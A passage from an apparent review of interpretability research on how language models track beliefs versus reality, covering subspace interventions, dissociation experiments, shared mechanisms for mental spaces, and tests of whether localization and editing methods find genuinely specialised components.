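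Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results on the restaurant stories, though the researchers replaced only whole vectors in these models and did not search for subspaces. Qwen also appeared to use the binding and answer lookbacks with three characters. Three characters make a better test than two because there is more than one wrong drink to choose from. None of the three models could reliably handle three characters when some could see others.

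Order labels seem to work less well for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 pairs or groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the models relied more on the names themselves or on a direct pointer to the answer. A model may therefore identify Carla's cup by its position in a short story but by Carla's name in one with many characters.

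Smaller models may not use the algorithm. Prakash and colleagues chose models that scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% without them and 9% with them, so it had little successful belief tracking to trace.

### Belief against reality

The restaurant stories also leave open how a model separates what somebody believes from what is true. Steele and colleagues studied this with pairs of statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each pair was followed by "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model had to supply the colour.

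Their method, *distributed alignment search*, looks for a small subspace instead of replacing whole vectors. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces the original vector $h_o$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + RR^{\top}(h_d - h_o),$$

where $h_d$ is the donor's vector. This changes only the part of $h_o$ that lies in the subspace. A training procedure adjusts $R$ until the swap makes the model give the donor's colour, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

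At the token that carries the colour, this search found the subspace mentioned earlier, which changes answers about belief and reality alike. Steele and colleagues call it a *value slot*. Even when they trained it only on questions about beliefs, it made the model complete "In fact the cup is" with the donor's colour. They measured this overlap as

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{effect on the other question} - \text{effect of a random subspace}}{\text{effect on its own question} - \text{effect of a random subspace}}.$$

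Transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, where 1 means that the subspace controls both answers equally well. It was also high in all five layers tested in a 7B model, and for stories about materials instead of colours. The slot evidently stores a value without determining whether the model outputs it as Anna's belief or as fact.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, a linear probe could tell from the vector at the colour token whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, with a balanced accuracy of 1.000 in layers 1–28. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "believes" or "In reality" comes just a few words earlier and attention can carry that information to the colour. The information is present, but the value slot is not where the model uses it to select an answer.

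### Selecting whose colour to report

The selection takes place at the question. Steele and colleagues took a vector from a separate text that states a belief about a different object in a different colour, for example "Ben believes the hat is green". They copied a small part of it into the final token of "The cup is", which the models usually completed with the real colour, red. The possible answers have different meanings:

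| Answer after the swap | What the swap did |
|---|---|
| Red | Nothing |
| Green | Copied the donor's colour |
| Blue | Made the model report Anna's belief |

The answer always changed to blue, never to green. A corresponding subspace for reality made the model report the real colour when it would otherwise have reported the belief. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces *routers*. The two routers were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2.

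A study of the colour token alone would miss this separation, and its conclusion would depend on its method. If researchers swapped the value slot, belief and reality answers would change together, suggesting that the model does not distinguish them. If they used only a probe, its perfect accuracy would suggest that the model distinguishes them at the colour token. The swap at the question shows that the model does distinguish belief from reality, but selects between them at another token.

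The router experiments use beliefs that the text states outright. Models also have to infer beliefs from what people see, as in the stories about two painters. Steele and colleagues found that stated and inferred beliefs mostly use the same value slot. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter the observer saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about visibility did not change stated beliefs.

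They suggest that a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues describe fills the slot when the model has to infer the belief. This would connect the two accounts, but the evidence for that step comes from changing the text, and they did not trace the lookback inside these models. They also have not shown that a router is the pointer in a lookback, since they did not test its effect on how queries match keys.

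Other reasons for caution are that the stories use only four colours and a few short templates, and that the 7B and 14B base models needed worked examples in the prompt. The routers also failed a secondary test in Qwen. Adding the belief router's signal to a question that already asked about a belief should have made no difference, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor vectors that differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that similar machinery handles fiction, counterfactuals and pictures.

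### Can a search find an algorithm that is not there?

Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that produces the predicted answer, so its success may reflect the power of the search as much as how the model works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this objection. If researchers can use any reversible function, however complicated, to match activations with variables, they can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task.

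The proof assumes that every text produces different activations and that every answer results from some activations. A flexible enough function can then identify the text from its activations and convert them into activations that produce the predicted answer. The function itself performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an old philosophical argument that, on a loose enough definition of "implements", almost any physical system implements any computation.

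The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They got 100% interchange intervention accuracy from untrained language models with random weights by using a flexible non-linear function. The function failed when the test sentences used new names, so testing on new material offers some protection.

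This objection applies less directly to the studies of belief. The main experiments by Prakash and colleagues replaced whole vectors, which requires no search. Steele and colleagues searched only for linear subspaces, which the proof does not cover. Linear searches can still mislead, because a subspace can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

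A vector with two coordinates shows how. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a text is about a belief and −1 when it is about reality, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate affects the answer but is 0 in both texts. The original vector is $(1, 0)$ and the donor's is $(-1, 0)$. Copying the whole vector does not affect the answer, because the second coordinate remains 0. But a search may choose the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

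$$h_{\text{new}} = (1,0) + d\,d^{\top}(-2, 0) = (0, -1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it had in neither text, and the answer may change. After the swap, a difference that otherwise has no effect on the answer can affect it. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a diagonal direction lets the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural.

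Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that such cases are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the definition of an illusion would also rule out sensible explanations, and that the reported cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The example suggests checking the subspace's effect against that of the whole vector. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in six models, at 4,630 combinations of layer and text region where copying whole vectors had no reliable effect. At 4,300 of them, a direction found by distributed alignment search did have an effect. They attribute most such excess effects to the training objective, which rewards a direction for moving the answer as far as possible.

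### Removing the routers

Steele and colleagues answer the objection partly by removing the routers from normal runs. No donor is involved. They subtract the part of the vector that lies in the router's subspace,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - RR^{\top}h,$$

and ask the model the usual questions. If the router were unrelated to how the model normally selects an answer, removing it should do little harm.

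| Model | Belief accuracy | Reality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 to 0.000 | 1.000 to 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 to 0.00 | 0.77 to 0.02 |

Without the belief router, the models tended to report the real colour when asked about Anna's belief. Without the reality router, they tended to report the colour Anna believed when asked about the real one. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or a router trained for a different position, made almost no difference in OLMo-2 and little in Qwen. These results are strong evidence that the routers' subspaces affect normal answers. The switch to the competing colour is more informative than a general drop in accuracy would be, because a damaged model could have named any colour.

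The reply is not conclusive. A misleading direction could pass this test too. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting the diagonal part of $(1,0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, so removal also changes the coordinate that affects the answer. Random subspaces are an easy comparison to beat, because eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain only about 0.2% of a vector's squared length on average. Replacing the router's contents with their average over belief and reality questions would remove less of the unrelated signal. Steele and colleagues could also compare each router swap with a swap of the whole vector at the same token, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

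Their best additional evidence is that the subspaces also work in cases the search did not train them on. For example, a value slot trained on beliefs also controls answers about reality, and a router trained with the word "believes" also works with "reckons" and "is convinced". A subspace that merely fitted the training examples would be unlikely to do either.

### What "where" means in these studies

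These studies define a location by its token position, range of layers and direction in the residual stream. For example, the label "second drink" is at the final token, in layers 34–52, along certain directions. The vector at "Bob" in those layers is in the same vector space but holds other information.

A list of units doesn't show at which tokens the units matter or which directions the model uses. Switching off a unit usually affects it at every token, so it may erase both a label at the question and something unrelated in the story. A direction can also be spread across every unit in a layer. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 units, any 41 of them (1% of the layer) account for only 1% of its squared length, and switching them off would barely weaken it. A model could therefore depend on a direction for its answers about beliefs without depending much on any small set of units.

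The model stores Anna's colour at one token and selects it at another, which is another reason the choice of token matters for the localizers. Even the direction may differ between kinds of story, as the restaurant stories and BigToM show. In both, the steps happened in the same order and in roughly the same layers.

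## Whether the located parts are specific to minds

A model may use an order label or a stored colour to answer a question about what Anna believes, and use the same components for texts that mention nobody. To find out whether a component is specific to minds, researchers have to remove or change it and then test the model on tasks that don't involve minds. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about patients. Han and colleagues give the example of damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere, which can severely impair language while leaving formal reasoning intact.

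### Single and double dissociations

Suppose an intact model correctly answers 90% of false-belief questions and 90% of questions about where objects are. Researchers switch off two sets of units, one at a time, and get these invented scores:

| Units switched off | False-belief questions (%) | Questions about objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Set A | 60 | 86 |
| Set B | 85 | 58 |

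Removing set A lowers false-belief accuracy by 30 points, but this drop alone doesn't show whether the set represents Nadia's belief or merely the drawer, since a model that has lost track of the drawer will do poorly on any question about the story. The questions about objects help to distinguish these possibilities, because without set A the model still locates objects almost as well as before. This is a *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one ability and largely spares another. The weights that Wu and colleagues selected do not show this pattern, since changing them also impaired copying and exam answers.

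A single dissociation can occur even if no part of the model is specialised. False-belief questions may take more steps, so that almost any damage would disrupt them first. The result for set B counts against that explanation, because removing set B harms the object questions far more than the false-belief ones. Together, the two results form a *double dissociation*. One set being more important overall cannot explain a difference along a row, where the damage is the same, and one task being harder cannot explain a difference down a column, where the task is the same.

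Even a double dissociation separates only the abilities the researchers tested, so set A might still be essential for an untested ability, such as saying what an old photograph shows.

### Arithmetic, irony and boxes

Jamaa and colleagues selected theory-of-mind units using belief and photograph stories, and arithmetic units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. In people, the arithmetic contrast activates the multiple demand network, a group of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. Switching off the top 1% of arithmetic units lowered accuracy on ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM more than switching off the top 1% of theory-of-mind units did. If the theory-of-mind units were specialised, switching them off should have lowered accuracy more.

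One explanation is that false-belief questions, like hard sums, depend heavily on working memory and attention. But even on three mathematical benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units did not do significantly more harm than removing random units. On one of these, MATH, removing the units that ranked lowest on the arithmetic contrast did the most harm. The arithmetic contrast may have picked out units whose removal disrupts a model in general. The comparison between the two localizers cannot settle this, because it does not show whether removing the arithmetic units harmed theory of mind more than removing random units would.

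Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for units shared between theory of mind and pragmatics, the part of language understanding that goes beyond literal meaning. For example, a listener has to recognise that "Great, we'll be early" is ironic when the speaker is stuck in traffic. According to a long-standing view in philosophy and linguistics, listeners do this by working out what the speaker intends. If that is right, units for theory of mind should matter for pragmatics too, so the researchers expected some overlap.

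Switching off the selected units lowered pragmatics scores by 0.30 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.20 to 0.39), similar to the drop in theory-of-mind scores. A model that starts at 70% would fall to about 63%. Switching off the control units lowered pragmatics scores by 0.07 less (0.02 to 0.12), a difference of about 1.6 percentage points for the same model. As with theory of mind, the difference came from the economic games and the two latent-beliefs localizers.

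This pattern would suggest shared social reasoning if basic language were clearly less affected. The estimated drop on two tests of grammar and simple inference was 0.13, smaller but very uncertain (−0.10 to 0.35). Pragmatics dropped by 0.17 more than basic language, but the interval (−0.07 to 0.41) includes zero, so the difference is not credible, nor was it for any of the eight localizers separately. With only two language datasets, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but it provides little evidence that one exists.

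Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the scores of 48 intact models. Models that did better on theory of mind tended to do better on pragmatics ($r = 0.68$), and theory-of-mind scores were a better predictor of pragmatics scores than basic language scores were. A shared social ability would explain this, but so would a general ability to follow a passage and draw conclusions from it, which grammar tests hardly measure.

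Tsvilodub and colleagues ran an additional experiment on 13 models that included an entity-tracking task, which does not involve minds. In this task, a text describes the contents of several numbered boxes and the model has to say what one of them contains. With most localizers, including the three behind the main results, switching off the selected units harmed entity tracking more than theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies, such as choosing "pigeon" to go with "bird" as "jacket" goes with "clothing", fell less or showed a different pattern. General damage to the model therefore does not fully explain the results, though they are reported as averages without a statistical test.

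They interpret their findings as suggestive evidence for "social world models", representations of mental states that a model reuses across social tasks. They add that theory of mind and pragmatics may also share entity tracking, which means keeping track of who and what a passage is about. Another interpretation is that the selected units mainly do this tracking. False-belief stories, ironic exchanges and descriptions of boxes all require it, but word analogies hardly do. Entity tracking alone could therefore explain the main pattern, whereas shared social reasoning alone doesn't explain why the box task was affected most.

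The rival interpretation must still explain how contrasting mental-state stories with controls could select tracking units, since a photograph story also has objects to track. The mental-state stories may have more characters and more relations between them. A better test would select a second set of units using descriptions of boxes and measure how removing it affects both tasks. If removing the theory-of-mind units impaired the belief task more, and removing the box units impaired the box task more, that would count against the rival interpretation. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only the theory-of-mind units, so their results correspond to a single row of the invented table.

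### A separate social domain

Han and colleagues did make comparisons in both directions, and they found the strongest evidence for specialisation. They interfered with the feed-forward neurons selected for one task while the model performed another, for every pair of their 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it would have had if the question had a different right answer, rather than setting it to zero.

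| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain (%) | Drop on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Neurons located using social tasks affected other social tasks about four times as much as they affected tasks from other domains. Social tasks also depended more on these neurons than on those located using other domains, which makes this a double dissociation. Setting neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results. The neurons located for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% if they were in different domains.

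Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that can represent such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. Checks on how similar the prompts were also suggested that vocabulary was not the whole explanation.

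The results for arithmetic differ from those of Jamaa and colleagues. Neurons from the formal tasks had only a small effect on other domains, which is another reason to suspect that the arithmetic localizer found units that matter for almost everything. But the two studies used different models, components and interventions, so this comparison is indirect.

The main limitation for theory of mind is the choice of tasks. Of the nine social tasks, three are about emotions, two about relationships and interactions, two about norms, and only one each about beliefs and goals. The nine tasks form 72 ordered pairs, only two of which connect the belief task with the goal task, so the average drop of 7.9% is weak evidence about beliefs in particular.

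None of the 37 other tasks involves an outdated photograph or a story in which objects move. The closest are probably Python exercises that require the model to track a variable's value. Han and colleagues provide good evidence that models use partly different neurons for social questions than for sums or questions about floating objects. They leave open whether a model treats Nadia's outdated belief differently from an outdated map.

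### Beliefs and photographs in the same heads

In the Dartmouth undergraduate thesis *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) directly compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles beliefs and photographs. Sahin used matched sets of prompts that varied what an agent believed, what the world was like and which answer was correct. These factors change together in a standard false-belief story, where a mismatch between belief and world always makes the original location the right answer. Varying them systematically helps to show which one an attention head tracks.

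Sahin used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a change in the answer passes through a component. Sahin then used representational similarity analysis to test whether prompts that shared a property, such as a mismatch with reality, produced similar activations. A group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation no longer matched the current state of the world. These heads influenced the answer whether the representation was somebody's belief or a photograph. A different group in later layers retrieved the answer word.

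Sahin concludes that models may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches reality. The result is also evidence that models are not simply recalling familiar plots, because a memorised answer would not need a separate step to detect the mismatch.

If this is right, the standard localizer cancels out much of the machinery behind false-belief answers, which may help explain why removing the units it selects often did little more harm than removing others. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found a small difference between the two kinds of story, which is consistent with this. In a model trained to develop a brain-like spatial layout, units chosen by contrasting belief stories with photograph stories had a selectivity of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with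 0.54 for units that distinguished arithmetic from both kinds of story. These figures measure how the units respond, so they don't show whether the model needs them.

Sahin studied only one model, and finding shared heads does not rule out additional heads that matter only for beliefs. The two kinds of story also differ, because an outdated photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, whereas a reader has to infer from Nadia's absence that she still has her old belief. So a general mismatch detector could receive its input from a step that deals only with minds.

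### Paintings, dreams and hypotheticals

Steele and colleagues, in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extended the comparison from photographs to many other contexts. A cup can be blue in reality but green in a painting, in Alice's opinion, in a dream, yesterday, or if things were different. Theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that they all result from one operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and assigns properties to things within it.

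The researchers trained a small subspace to switch a model's answer from the real colour to the colour in one kind of context. They then used the same subspace, unchanged, in other contexts. They measured how well it transferred with the index from their study of belief and reality. The index is 0 if the subspace does no better in the new context than a random subspace, and 1 if it works as well as in the context it was trained on. They decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism.

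| Model | Answers switched, own context (%) | Answers switched, other contexts (%) | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 81–85 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100 | 92 | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100 | 79–84 | 0.71 |

Two of the three models only just passed, and subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. But random subspaces switched only 28–38% of answers, so much of the mechanism must be shared. Subspaces trained on statements about the past even worked in 81–90% of cases for statements about the future.

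The models' representations of beliefs differed from those of hypotheticals no more than representations of unrelated kinds of context typically differed from each other. The method could detect groups, because contexts of a similar kind, such as the past and yesterday, had more similar representations than contexts of different kinds. If models had a separate system for representing other people's beliefs, we would expect a larger difference between beliefs and hypotheticals.

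Each of these texts contrasted reality with just one other context, so a subspace that encoded only "something other than reality" would transfer to every context without distinguishing Alice's belief from a painting. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the signals for two such contexts differ. In a separate experiment with larger models, they used texts about what Alice believes now and what she used to believe. The subspaces that selected these two beliefs had no effect on each other, although both drew on the same stored values. Models can evidently form separate selectors when a text requires them, so "one format" describes the results better than "one switch".

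The experiments with the three small models also used beliefs that the text states outright. The study of belief and reality examined how larger models infer a belief from what somebody saw. That step is more likely to be specific to minds, because a painting, unlike a person, cannot see or fail to see an event.

Another result weakens this candidate somewhat. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on inferred beliefs controlled inferred facts about paintings almost completely (0.996 on a scale where 1 is full control). Subspaces trained on stated values controlled stated and inferred values in other contexts about equally well (0.77 and 0.75). The model seems to store inferred values in the same form whether or not they concern a mind. The step from "Carol did not see Ben" to the stored value may still be specific to minds. Prakash and colleagues' visibility lookback is the most detailed account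 of that step, but nobody has tested whether models use the same lookback to work out what a camera recorded.

### Attributing minds to machines

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, separated two abilities that both sound like theory of mind: working out what somebody believes or wants, and judging whether something, such as a robot or the model itself, has a mind. They suppressed an internal signal associated with safety training in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared the models' answers before and after.

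On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of how far chatbots have minds rose by 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 for other technology and 1.6 for animals. The models also attributed more consciousness to themselves (+2.1). Accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not change significantly (+2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points). In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning had moved the representation of mind attribution away from the representation associated with safety, but the relation between safety and theory of mind had not detectably changed.

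This is a single dissociation, because Kim and colleagues did not find an intervention that harms theory of mind and leaves judgements about machines unchanged. A non-significant result is also weak evidence of no effect, especially on the benchmark where accuracy fell by 4.2 points ($p = 0.063$), because the data are still compatible with a loss of eight points. The ratings may also reflect what a model is willing to assert more than any ability to recognise minds.

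The dissociation helps to decide what theory of mind includes, because a model can apparently reason about a person's beliefs equally well whether or not it describes chatbots as conscious. But the intervention also left performance on general knowledge and on questions about the facts of a story unaffected, so the experiment does not favour a specialised system for beliefs over a general one.

### What models learn first

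If a model answers false-belief questions with general mechanisms, it should be able to follow ordinary events before it can track beliefs about them. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. They used the passages that Trott and colleagues had given to 41 fully trained models and added questions about plain facts, such as where the shovel was at the end of the story and who had moved it.

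Models generally learned to answer the factual questions earlier and more accurately than the false-belief questions. Only large models with a great deal of training succeeded on false beliefs, and only late in training. Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. At the end of the first stage of training, the two larger OLMo 2 models beat chance on false beliefs only if the last sentence contained a word such as "thinks". When that sentence described the character looking for the object, they did worse than chance. Later fine-tuning considerably improved the 13B model's performance on those passages.

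This order, with factual questions answered before false-belief questions, fits the general-machinery account, but it would also fit a specialised system that takes longer to learn. Working out where Nadia thinks her keys are requires knowing where she put them, so any successful method needs what the factual questions test. To show that a model reuses the earlier machinery, researchers would have to find the components that produce the factual answers early in training and test whether the later false-belief answers depend on them.

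A mistake by OLMo 2 13B is more informative than the order. When asked about the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the model gave more weight to the old location if the other character had missed the move. It behaved as if it had detected that someone's information was out of date without firmly linking this to the right person. A general mismatch detector like the one Sahin describes could fail in this way. An immature system for tracking minds could too, but keeping different people's beliefs apart is one of the main functions of such a system.

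### Does general machinery count as theory of mind?

If models answer false-belief questions by combining entity tracking, a mismatch detector and a way of selecting one context out of several, whether that counts as theory of mind depends partly on the definition. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the term. It can refer to the fact that people attribute mental states, or to a particular way of doing so, in which they use a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from actions. Similarly, someone asking whether a system can multiply might care only about correct products or also about how the system gets them.

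In the first sense, general machinery can count as theory of mind. A system that reliably infers what people believe and predicts what they will do has the ability, whatever else its parts are used for. People also use memory and attention to follow Nadia's story, and that doesn't mean they lack theory of mind.

Programming offers a more precise version of this argument. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in human thought, a theory of mind is like a small programming language with special terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A programmer can combine these terms to describe any number of people and what they think about each other. The paper notes that programmers often build such a language as a library, a set of functions written in a general-purpose language like Python. The functions use Python's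 ordinary loops and conditions, but together they form a language for one subject. By analogy, a model's entity tracking and context selection could be the general-purpose language, and theory of mind could be a particular way of combining them.

The analogy also supports the opposite answer. A library about minds contains rules such as that people who miss a change keep their old belief, or that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. Detecting a mismatch and selecting a context are closer to general-purpose operations like Python's "if". On this view, researchers have found the general-purpose language but not yet the library. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues use a strict definition of this kind, on which theory of mind requires a causal model of mental states and behaviour. A mismatch detector could find the right answer about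 Nadia's keys without representing that she wants them or that her belief will guide her search.

An experiment by Steele and colleagues shows why the link to behaviour needs a separate test. They gave models a rule for sorting objects by colour, with blue and green objects going to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace always changed the model's answer about an object's colour but never its answer about who would get the object. Intervening on another always changed the answer about who would get the object, and changed the colour answer in 32% of cases. The two effects were less clearly separated in Falcon3-3B. If beliefs and predicted actions are similarly separable, researchers could change a model's answer about where Nadia thinks her keys are without changing its answer about where she will look.

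A parallel dispute exists about people. Patients who failed both false-belief and false-photograph tasks had lost something that both tasks require. Psychologists can regard it either as part of theory of mind or as something theory of mind depends on. Calling it part of theory of mind does not make it specific to minds, because the photograph task requires it too, and the same reasoning applies to units in a language model. Under the broad definition, we can say that a model has theory of mind while denying that any of the units found so far are "theory-of-mind units".

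The strict definition suggests different experiments, which would test how beliefs differ from photographs. Nadia can update her belief about where her keys are if she learns by phone that Tom has moved them, but a printed photograph stays as it was. Her beliefs also combine with her desires. If she thinks there is a wasp in the kitchen and wants to avoid it, she will go to another room, so the right prediction differs from the place named in her belief. If removing a component disrupted these predictions but left answers about photographs, boxes and stated beliefs intact, it would be a much better candidate for a part that deals specifically with minds.

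## Testing localization methods where the answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which components a language model uses to answer a question about Nadia's keys, so a method could select the wrong ones without anyone noticing. To find out how easily this happens, researchers have tested localization methods on systems they understand and compared the selected locations with random ones. The methods often produced convincing results at locations with no special role.

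### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The MOS 6502 is a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know what every part of it does, and a simulator can reproduce the state of all its 3,510 transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the chip to test the methods of brain research. In one experiment, they removed single transistors and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

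Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 or so stopped some games but not others, and in some cases only one. Under the logic of double dissociation, these results would imply that the chip has separate parts for Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

The processor has no parts dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and removing a transistor makes a game fail if the game needs the circuit it belongs to. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the results would carry over to other games. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum.

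A false-belief story is more like a whole game run on a chip than a single operation. Units that matter for such stories but not for arithmetic might only distinguish between two locations. The social neurons found by Han and colleagues are less open to this objection because their effects carried over to other social tasks. The comparison with a chip also has limits, since engineers designed the chip from reusable parts, while training might produce more specialised parts in a language model.

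### Editing facts where they do not seem to be

Researchers often test a proposed location by changing something there and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

They located each fact with *causal tracing*. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", this method adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model lose the answer "Seattle". It then restores the original vectors at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

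$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

In this example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the vectors in some layers raises it to 0.46, the effect for those layers is about 0.5.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward network so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

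These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the apparent effect of the choice of layer probably comes from failures in the last one. But because an edit can succeed in almost any layer, a successful edit is also weak evidence about where a fact was stored.

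Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that more closely resembled causal tracing. In one, they added noise to the subject and edited the weights to bring back the true answer. Tracing predicted the success of these edits somewhat better, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

### Random heads that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took this further by looking for the best possible edit at each location. They started with the head-steering method that Zhu and colleagues also used for beliefs, and applied it to truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

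Like Zhu and colleagues, they steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, but towards truthful answers. This improved the answers significantly more than steering random sets of 16 heads did ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

However, the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes. If truthful and false answers produce similar activations in a head, its probe will be inaccurate and its steering direction will be poor. The random heads may therefore have failed because their steering directions were poor. To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads.

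The training data were questions with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer before and after the edit, training minimises

$$\left[\log\left(\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} \Big/ \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2.$$

The edit should make the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one, but only up to a limit set by $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target is to multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The limit discourages edits that distort the model's other behaviour.

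In each layer, the edit adds

$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $b_h$ is the direction added to head $h$, and $W_h$ converts a head's output into the form used in the residual stream. The strength of the edit depends on how closely $o$, the outputs of all the heads in the layer, matches a learned pattern $a$. Training adjusts only $a$ and $b_h$.

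Training edits to the 16 heads chosen by probing made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as training edits to every head. Editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. When the researchers edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the result of editing every head, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

These edits were slightly less local than "at a single head" suggests, because only the added directions were restricted to the chosen heads, while the pattern $a$ could depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment also covered just one model and one behaviour, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to change from many places. The probed heads did keep a small advantage when the model rated fixed answers instead of writing its own.

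This result makes steering weaker evidence of where beliefs are located. Zhu and colleagues did not train equally good edits for random heads, and those edits might have worked just as well. Monitoring only the selected heads could also miss a change in behaviour that came through other heads.

### Many circuits for one small network

Even with a perfect test of whether a set of components reproduces a behaviour, more than one set may pass. The problem is easiest to see in the story of Noor and the milk. A statement about the milk is true for Noor if she missed the swap or the statement names the new milk, but not both. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR. A network could compute it in at least two ways:

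- (missed or new) and not (missed and new)
- (missed and not new) or (new and not missed)

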